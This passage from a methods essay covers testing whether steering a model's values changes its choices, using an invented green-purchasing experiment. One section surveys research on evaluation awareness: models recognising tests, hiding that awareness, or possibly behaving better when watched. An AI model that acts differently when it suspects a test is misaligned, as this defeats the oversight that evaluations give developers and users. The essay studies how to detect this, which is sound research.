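The question about price matters because an assistant that pays a 5% premium may care about emissions, or it may have overlooked the price. Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Newer models did better, and a 10% discount greatly reduced the errors.

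Position on the page can also affect a model's choice. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns. Asking a model to ignore position made no significant difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, its preference moved from the bottom row to the top. The researchers should therefore list the green supplier first in half the runs and use one version of the model throughout.

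The amount of text about each supplier needs the same care. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms for a user and calculated how much more the models would pay for each feature. Cutting a clause about breakfast and cocktails from the description of the hotel's club almost halved the value of club access. Adding two sentences about boats and sunsets roughly doubled the value of a harbour view for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Similarly, giving the green supplier a paragraph about its forests and its competitor only one line could produce a large effect without any steering.

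Even neutral rewording can change the results. In the hotel study, three paraphrases of the prompt had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro but a large effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Fish and colleagues found that their scores varied little across 36 versions of a prompt about choosing between money now and money later. Researchers can't know beforehand whether their model or task is sensitive to wording, so they need several wordings of each purchase.

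### Finding the switching premium

The table shows invented results. The last two rows come from separate conversations with the same system prompts.

| | No value | Environment before cost | Cost before environment | Direct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys green at a 0% premium | 88% | 92% | 69% | 99% |
| Buys green at 5% | 73% | 80% | 45% | 99% |
| Buys green at 10% | 50% | 60% | 23% | 98% |
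| Buys green at 20% | 12% | 17% | 4% | 97% |
| Premium at which it switches | 10% | 12% | 4% | Above 20% |
| Highest premium it says it would pay | 8% | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Environmental questionnaire, 0 to 10 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 |

To find the premium at which the assistant switches suppliers, the researchers fit a curve to its choices:

*P*(green) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *bx*))

Here *x* is the premium in per cent, *a* measures how strongly the assistant favours the green supplier when prices are equal, and *b* measures how much each percentage point of premium weakens that preference. The assistant buys from each supplier half the time at the switching premium, *x* = *a*/*b*. Without an assigned value, *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.2, so the switching premium is 10%. With the value, *a* rises to 2.4 and the switching premium to 12%. Yamin and colleagues fitted costs to medical decisions in a similar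 way.

A test sometimes finds no switching point. In the hotel study, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheapest room when the user was a student on a tight budget, so Reusens and colleagues could not calculate how much it would pay for anything else. The direct order has the opposite effect here, and the researchers can report only that the switching premium is above 20%.

The stated premium is useful because it is in the same units as the switching premium. Steering raised the premium the assistant said it would pay by 12 percentage points and the premium it did pay by 2, so the change in its choices was about a sixth of the change in its statements. No such ratio could be calculated in the earlier example of a $100 gift.

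A broad questionnaire is harder to compare with the purchases. In the table, the assigned value raised the questionnaire score by 2 points and the direct order raised it by only 0.3, yet the order affected what the assistant bought far more. Someone who chose between the two prompts by questionnaire score would have picked the one with less effect on purchases.

Stated premiums also have problems. Kunkel and colleagues asked models to put prices on pollution and on protecting nature, and the answers correlated only weakly with the models' environmental attitudes. They warn against reading much into the weak correlation, because the models may have misunderstood the questions. The same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question asked for billions or trillions. Researchers should ask for the premium both as a percentage and in dollars, and check that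 the answers agree.

### How many purchases?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in green purchases from 50% to 60% at the 10% premium. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent purchases they need with each prompt is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

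The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two risks. With *p*₁ = .5 and *p*₂ = .6, the result is 7.84 × .49 / .01, or about 385.

It may seem enough to write 20 scenarios and run each one 20 times, for 400 purchases. But runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, because they share the same product, the same suppliers and the same wording. If the correlation between answers within a scenario is .1, the 400 purchases provide only as much information as

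400 / (1 + (20 − 1) × .1) = 400 / 2.9 ≈ 138

independent ones. With 138 purchases, the researchers could reliably detect a rise from 50% to about 66%, but would often miss a rise to 60%.

More runs of the same 20 scenarios can't solve this. At a correlation of .1, even a million runs would count as fewer than 200 independent purchases. Adding scenarios helps much more, since 56 scenarios run 20 times each, or 108 run five times each, would be equivalent to about 385. At a temperature of 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeats add almost nothing. Reusens and colleagues used that setting for their main results, with 240 different pairs of rooms.

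All four prompts should use the same scenarios, which would make these figures conservative. A scenario that makes the green supplier attractive does so under every prompt, so comparing the prompts cancels much of that effect. The effect of steering will still vary between scenarios, and the researchers can estimate that variation with a small pilot.

### Would the assistant do the same outside a test?

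A model that can tell when it is being tested may show the assigned value only in tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give .5, and the models scored between .76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and .89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

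A model can recognise a test without acting differently in it, and the evidence on whether models do act differently is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic used activation steering to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention that it was in a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when a scenario tempted it to. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found a gap in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which mentioning the test had a limited effect on behaviour. This work mostly concerns safety, so we don't know how much it applies to a priority such as putting the environment before cost.

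Comparing the four prompts partly corrects for the assistant recognising the test. If recognition makes the assistant buy greener products to the same extent under every prompt, the differences between prompts stay the same. The comparison fails if recognition makes the assistant follow its assigned value more closely, because steering would then have a larger effect in the test than in real use.

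It is also difficult to find out whether the assistant recognised the test. Researchers can ask it afterwards, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether it had noticed while it was working. The question itself may suggest the idea. The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. When asked the purpose of realistic work assignments from GDPval, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance, but when Li and colleagues asked where the same assignments came from, it usually identified them as tests.

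Reading the assistant's reasoning for signs of suspicion will miss many cases where it has noticed the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found activation patterns in six open models that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. But when the models answered questions from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the pattern was also a poor predictor of which replies would mention a test (the correlations were below .19). A reply that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one. The patterns aren't a dependable detector either, since they may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and everyday messages.

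The researchers can make the purchases look more like real work by using the company's own order forms, supplier emails and approval steps. Two suppliers that differ only in price and emissions are a clue that the purchase is a test. Allouah and colleagues avoid this by randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, then estimating the effect of each one statistically. The purchasing test could vary delivery times and supplier ratings in the same way, but it would then need more purchases.

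Another remedy is to take real conversations and have the model under test write a new final reply. But if another model wrote the earlier replies, its style remains. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of conversations and found that which model wrote the original still affected whether a conversation looked like a test. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

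Researchers with access to a model's activations can also steer it toward treating the task as real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that other researchers had trained to add a particular kind of note to its code only during tests. Steering it this way made it add these notes less often. But this is a second intervention on top of the assigned value, and it could directly change what the assistant buys. Researchers using it in the purchasing test would have to apply it under all four prompts and check that the assistant still read the quotes correctly.

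A simpler check is to run the purchases in two versions, one announced as a test and one made as realistic as possible. If the assigned value raises green purchases by 10 points in both, the assistant's recognition of the test probably doesn't explain the effect. If the increase appears only in the announced version, the company shouldn't expect greener purchasing in real use. The check is weaker if the assistant recognises both versions as tests. To reduce that risk, the company could let the assistant process real purchase requests alongside its staff and record what it would have ordered.

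### Reading the results

The researchers should decide in advance the largest change in the share of green purchases that they would ignore. If they choose five percentage points, "no change" in the table means that the whole margin of error lies within five points of zero. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, this takes about 770 independent purchases per prompt, twice as many as they need to detect a 10-point rise.

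| Stated values | Purchases | Direct order and knowledge check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | The order changes purchases, and the model understands the quotes | No steering |
| Greener | No change | The same | Steering of speech only |
| Greener or unchanged | Greener with the value, but not with its opposite | The same | Steering of conduct |
| Any result | No change | The order changes nothing, or the model misreads the quotes | The test can't tell |

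In the invented results, green purchases rise by 10 percentage points at the 10% premium. With 385 independent purchases per prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, so steering changed the assistant's conduct, though perhaps by less than the five points the researchers consider important. With the equivalent of only 138 independent purchases per prompt, the interval would run from about −2 to 22 points. The data would then fit both steering that changed only the assistant's speech and a large change in its conduct, and the researchers would need more scenarios to tell which had occurred.

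## Which evidence should count, and for what claim?

In the invented purchasing test, one prompt did better on the questionnaire and another did better on the purchases. A researcher who studies how models answer surveys and a company that pays for the boxes could rank those prompts differently, and both could be right. Much of the disagreement about which evidence counts comes from people making different claims, though some remains even when they are assessing the same claim.

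### When the answer is the product

Researchers sometimes simulate a survey by having a model answer in the role of many different people, then use the answers to estimate what a real population thinks. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) describes early work in which GPT-3, given demographic descriptions, reproduced the pattern of answers in an American election survey. Someone who wants such estimates doesn't need to know which boxes the model would order.

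Questionnaire answers are also easy to collect. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gathered about 258,000 of them from 25 models, but human ratings of only 300 samples of the models' writing. A rating of 5 out of 6 also needs little interpretation, whereas someone has to decide which values a paragraph expresses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared five automatic ways of deciding this, and two of them picked the same leading value as the reference method in only about a third of the texts. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* similarly defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and manageable basis for large comparisons, but accepts that fixed answers miss much of a model's political reasoning.

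But a simulated survey's answers still have to match those of real people. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models to answer 180 survey questions as people from 15 countries would. With a plain prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this to 1.9 times, so one country's real answers were still, on average, a better guide to another country's opinions than a model's imitation of them. Part of the distance may come from averaging, because a country's average answer rarely lies at the end of a scale and a single reply from a model often does. Even so, researchers can rely on simulated answers only for populations and questions where they have checked them against real people.

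### When the choice does the damage

A refund assistant that rates fairness 6 out of 6 still harms customers if it rejects valid claims. This is the main reason to judge a steered model by its choices. The other reason is that its answers about its values may depend on how someone words the question.

The best-known evidence for this comes from *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues. They found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test. Ten of these studies used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a usable answer. In most of the unusable replies, the model said it couldn't express an opinion.

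They then gave two models ten near-identical wordings of the question. When they asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between where the test placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Finally, they had the models write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

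These models date from 2023, and the writing prompts still asked for an opinion, so the study provides little evidence about how political steering affects other work. Later studies find smaller effects of wording in some settings. Rakshit and colleagues report that rewording their questions mostly changed how strongly a model encouraged or discouraged a value, and seldom switched it from one to the other. Choices may be even more stable. Huang and colleagues found that wording moderately affected questionnaire scores but barely affected results on their decision tasks. In *GYROval* (2026), models chose between responses to described situations, and turning on extended reasoning left 90% to 97% of the choices unchanged.

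Choices can also reflect how the options are presented rather than the model's values, though. When Chetvergov and colleagues swapped the order of two options, this significantly affected the choices of all 18 model configurations with enough data, by up to about 16 percentage points.

The more basic objection is that one choice is consistent with many ways of ranking values. Suppose each choice sets exactly one of Schwartz's ten values against another. The ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and choosing security over achievement rules out only half of them. Because 2²¹ is smaller than the number of orders, it takes at least 22 such choices to guarantee finding the right one, even if the model never errs. Real choices usually involve several values at once, and a mistaken belief about the facts can lead to the same choice as a different priority.

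A company that uses its assistant for one fixed task can ignore this objection. If it only wants to know whether the assistant approves valid refunds, it can count how many of them the assistant approves without knowing the values behind those decisions. It needs to know more about those values to predict what the assistant will do with a kind of case it hasn't tested.

### Several values, several methods

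In 1959, before Donald Campbell argued that acts demand more than words, he and Donald Fiske proposed a way to use both as evidence. They advised researchers to measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations between the measures. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and should agree more closely than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

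Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model and independently assigns each one a strength for security and a strength for benevolence. Each version then fills in a questionnaire and makes a set of choices. The table gives invented correlations across the versions.

| | Security, questionnaire | Benevolence, questionnaire | Security, choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence, questionnaire | .60 | | |
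| Security, choices | .45 | .10 | |
| Benevolence, choices | .12 | .40 | .30 |

The questionnaire and the choices agree about security (.45) and benevolence (.40). They agree much less when the questionnaire score for one value is compared with choices about the other (.10 and .12), so the agreement is specific to each value. If all four figures had been about .45, the developer would have learned only that some versions seem nicer than others by every measure.

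The highest correlation, however, is between two different values on the same questionnaire, even though the developer assigned these values independently. This is probably because some versions give high ratings to everything. If steering toward security had also strengthened benevolence, security ratings should predict benevolent choices too, and they hardly do. A developer who had only the questionnaire would have mistaken much of this tendency for successful steering.

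Researchers need both of Campbell and Fiske's criteria: different methods should give similar scores for the same trait, and scores for different traits should correlate only weakly. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two methods of scoring psychological traits from text. Scores for different traits correlated only weakly, but so did the two methods' scores for the same trait (.06 on average), which means the scores met only the second criterion.

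In experiments with real models, the result depends a lot on what the researchers compare. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models personas based on well-known people, fictional characters and chatbot users. Each persona rated itself on six traits, chose what to do in 30 situations and answered 18 open questions. For the well-known people and fictional characters, self-ratings correlated .80 on average with the choices and .71 with the open answers. Across methods, scores for the same trait agreed more than scores for different traits in 63% to 75% of the comparisons, depending on the source of the personas. The rate expected by chance is 50%, so the traits are only moderately distinct.

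Contreras compared 25 models' self-ratings, made without personas, with people's ratings of what the models wrote. The two correlated only .09 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while readers rated it slightly more guarded. The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual standards. It covered habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, so the mismatch can't be explained by human personality tests measuring the wrong traits.

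The two results are compatible, because the persona study kept the same description in the prompt for all three tasks. A developer who steers by prompt can therefore expect more agreement between a model's stated values and its choices than one who relies on what a model says about its default habits, at least while the prompt stays in place.

Several methods can also share a flaw. Zhang and colleagues warn that one model produced all three of their measures, so that model's general style may explain some of the agreement. Contreras found a related problem when language models rated the writing. Models' self-ratings of how responsive they were to users correlated .53 with model judges' ratings but only .18 with human readers' ratings. A developer who used only model judges would have thought the questionnaire worked well on this trait.

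Even with good methods, a developer still has to decide what to do when their results disagree. Chetvergov and colleagues had models respond to the same 5,144 situations in three ways, by rating possible responses, choosing between them, and writing their own. The typical order of a model's values correlated .73 between ratings and choices, but only .43 between ratings and free answers. In one case, GLM-4.7 rated a response about emotional support and financial advice highest, consistently chose a different one in direct comparisons, and then wrote about legal options and safety. The researchers argue against averaging such results into one profile, because the average hides which task produced which value. They would have a developer make a separate claim for each task, which is more accurate but doesn't provide the single answer that many people want from a test.

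### Perhaps there is no stable value to find

A more radical view is that the methods disagree because models have no stable values to measure. On this view, a model responds to each prompt, and "its values" are a pattern researchers impose on the responses.

Khan and colleagues give the strongest evidence that a model's answers depend on how it is asked. Reversing the order of the answer options, or having the model reply in words instead of numbers, often shifted its answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They also tested a task closer to a real decision, in which models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for a written reason significantly changed the models' preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job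 applicant or career coach. If they are right, testing models with choices instead of questionnaires won't remove this sensitivity.

Mazeika and colleagues claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a scale that included "no preference", and GPT-4o picked that option every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries appeared again. They conclude that the question format had largely produced the ranking. But training could easily teach a model to answer "no preference", and a model that gives that answer every time might still favour one country when a task requires it to send a single shipment of medicine somewhere.

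Nguyen and Ahmad object that Khan and colleagues treat instability as one thing. They separate the variation between repeated runs from the variation between wordings, and compare both with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio of noise to signal is the variation in a model's answers between runs plus the variation between wordings, divided by the difference between models. For example, if answers vary by 0.3 points between runs and 0.5 between wordings, and models differ by 1 point, the ratio is 0.8. When the ratio is above 1, noise could hide the difference between this model and the others. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, including six of the ten questions for GPT-4o. Instability is therefore common, but it varies by question and model, and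 a developer can measure it before relying on an answer.

One weakness of the ratio is that it is also high when every model gives nearly the same answer, even if none of them is erratic. To judge steering, a developer could replace the denominator with the change that steering causes.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) offers a more precise version of the radical view. Five models made over 1.2 million choices between two options, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The context changed the choices far more than paraphrasing did. The median shift in the models' exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. For example, a model that values one life in one region as much as two in another when it has no context might value it as much as about five when writing a news article. But the models mostly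 ranked broad categories of outcome in the same order in every context. The shifts were also systematic, since all five models leaned toward countries of the Global South when writing a video script.

The best reply to the claim that there are no values to find is that a pattern is still a pattern if it depends on the context in a predictable way. A bank's assistant works in only one context, and models can be very consistent within a single format, as Zhou and Ackerman's fitted rankings showed. Khan and colleagues accept that stability may hold in specific circumstances and don't call such evaluations fundamentally invalid. Their evidence counts heavily against the claim that a model has a given value everywhere. It counts much less against the claim that a steered assistant puts security first when it advises this bank's customers, provided that someone has tested it on that work. Röttger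 and colleagues recommend limiting claims in this way.

### People who act against what they profess

Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question about people, whether someone who acts against a belief they sincerely profess actually holds it. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs" (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely concludes that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she expects less of her Black students before they have spoken, and is surprised when one of them makes a clever remark.

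Some philosophers hold that Juliet's considered judgment settles the question. Tamar Gendler's work supports this view. She describes tourists who tremble on a glass walkway over a canyon even though they believe it is safe, and she attributes their fear to a more automatic response, which she calls an alief. On this account, Juliet believes in equality but has a contrary alief. By the same reasoning, a steered model that endorses security does value it, but fails to apply that value when it gives reckless loan advice.

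It is hard to say what would count as a sincere judgment in a model. Juliet reached her conclusion by weighing evidence and could defend it in an argument, whereas survey fine-tuning rewards a model for producing a number. Someone who takes this view should at least check that the model still endorses security when the question is reworded, and that it uses security as a reason when working through unlabelled cases.

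Others hold that action settles belief. In the nineteenth century Alexander Bain tied belief to readiness to act, and on a strict version of that view Juliet doesn't believe in equality at all. On the same view, a model that keeps recommending risky loans doesn't value security, whatever its questionnaire answers are. But people sometimes act against their beliefs out of habit. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters knows that a bridge is closed and still drives toward it, and it would be odd to say that he believes it is open. Similarly, a model that picks a supplier because it is listed first hasn't revealed a value. Defenders of the action view therefore need a pattern of choices across varied tasks that such habits don't explain.

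Schwitzgebel treats belief as a set of dispositions to speak, reason, feel and act in certain ways. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality and lacks others. He concludes that she is in between, and that we should describe her pattern instead of insisting on a yes or no. Leaving feelings aside, we can apply the rest of this account to a model. A developer could report that a steered model rates security highly and mentions it in its advice, but approves risky loans when the borrower is a friend. Calling the model "in between" doesn't settle whether a company should release it, but this fuller description may, because the company can see whether the model fails in the kind of case its customers will bring.

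### The user's words and the user's conduct

All of this assumes that we know which values the model should have. A developer who personalises a model usually takes those values from what the user says, but users also act against their stated values.

Suppose a user's survey answers put health before price, but she chose the cheaper, less healthy product in eight of her last ten grocery orders. A developer uses her survey answers to steer a shopping assistant. The assistant predicts nine of her next ten survey answers, but it matches only two of her ten orders because it would have picked the healthier product every time. The assistant's own answers and choices agree perfectly, so testing it for a value–action gap would not reveal the mismatch with her purchases.

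VISTA, the survey-based method from section 1, shows how easily a test can leave out conduct. Xu and colleagues built it on the premise that a person's values stay largely consistent across tasks. On the World Values Survey, it could stop after 6% of the questions and keep 94% of the benefit of asking them all. That benefit was an improvement in predicting people's other survey answers, not their conduct.

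Two studies from 2026 directly compare people's stated preferences with those shown by their choices or ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used data from 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, were to them in a chatbot's answers, and had then rated several models' answers to the same prompts. People who cared more about a quality did favour models that other people considered strong on it, but they didn't give higher ratings to answers that scored better on a textual measure of that quality. So whether people acted on their priorities depended on how the researchers measured the quality, much as it does for models.

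Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, which fits the compatibility principle. But past ratings didn't solve the problem of personalisation. The median person had only six conversations, and adding any kind of personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

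Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the past choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, a difference of less than half a question out of 13. Two past choices were as useful for prediction as the written instructions.

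The instructions did worse mainly because people found their preferences hard to put into words. When an AI system facing the same lotteries wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. People who had to pick one of the two agents also picked the more accurate one no more often than chance. Choices under risk have an unusually simple structure, so the advantage of past choices over instructions may be larger or smaller in shopping or writing.

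A model may also misjudge a user even when it has a good description. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, flats and hotel rooms. A person who would pay $50 more for one flight than another should also accept a $50 charge to switch to the preferred flight. The models' estimates often broke rules like this by large amounts, so no single set of preferences could explain them.

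In the grocery example, the user's survey answers conflict with her past orders, and the developer can't tell from these alone which the assistant should follow. The user may have given the answers that sounded best, in which case her orders are the better guide. Or she may want to eat better and keep failing, in which case an assistant that copied her orders would help her fail. The developer could show her the conflict, ask which she wants the assistant to follow, and then judge the assistant's choices against the one she picks.
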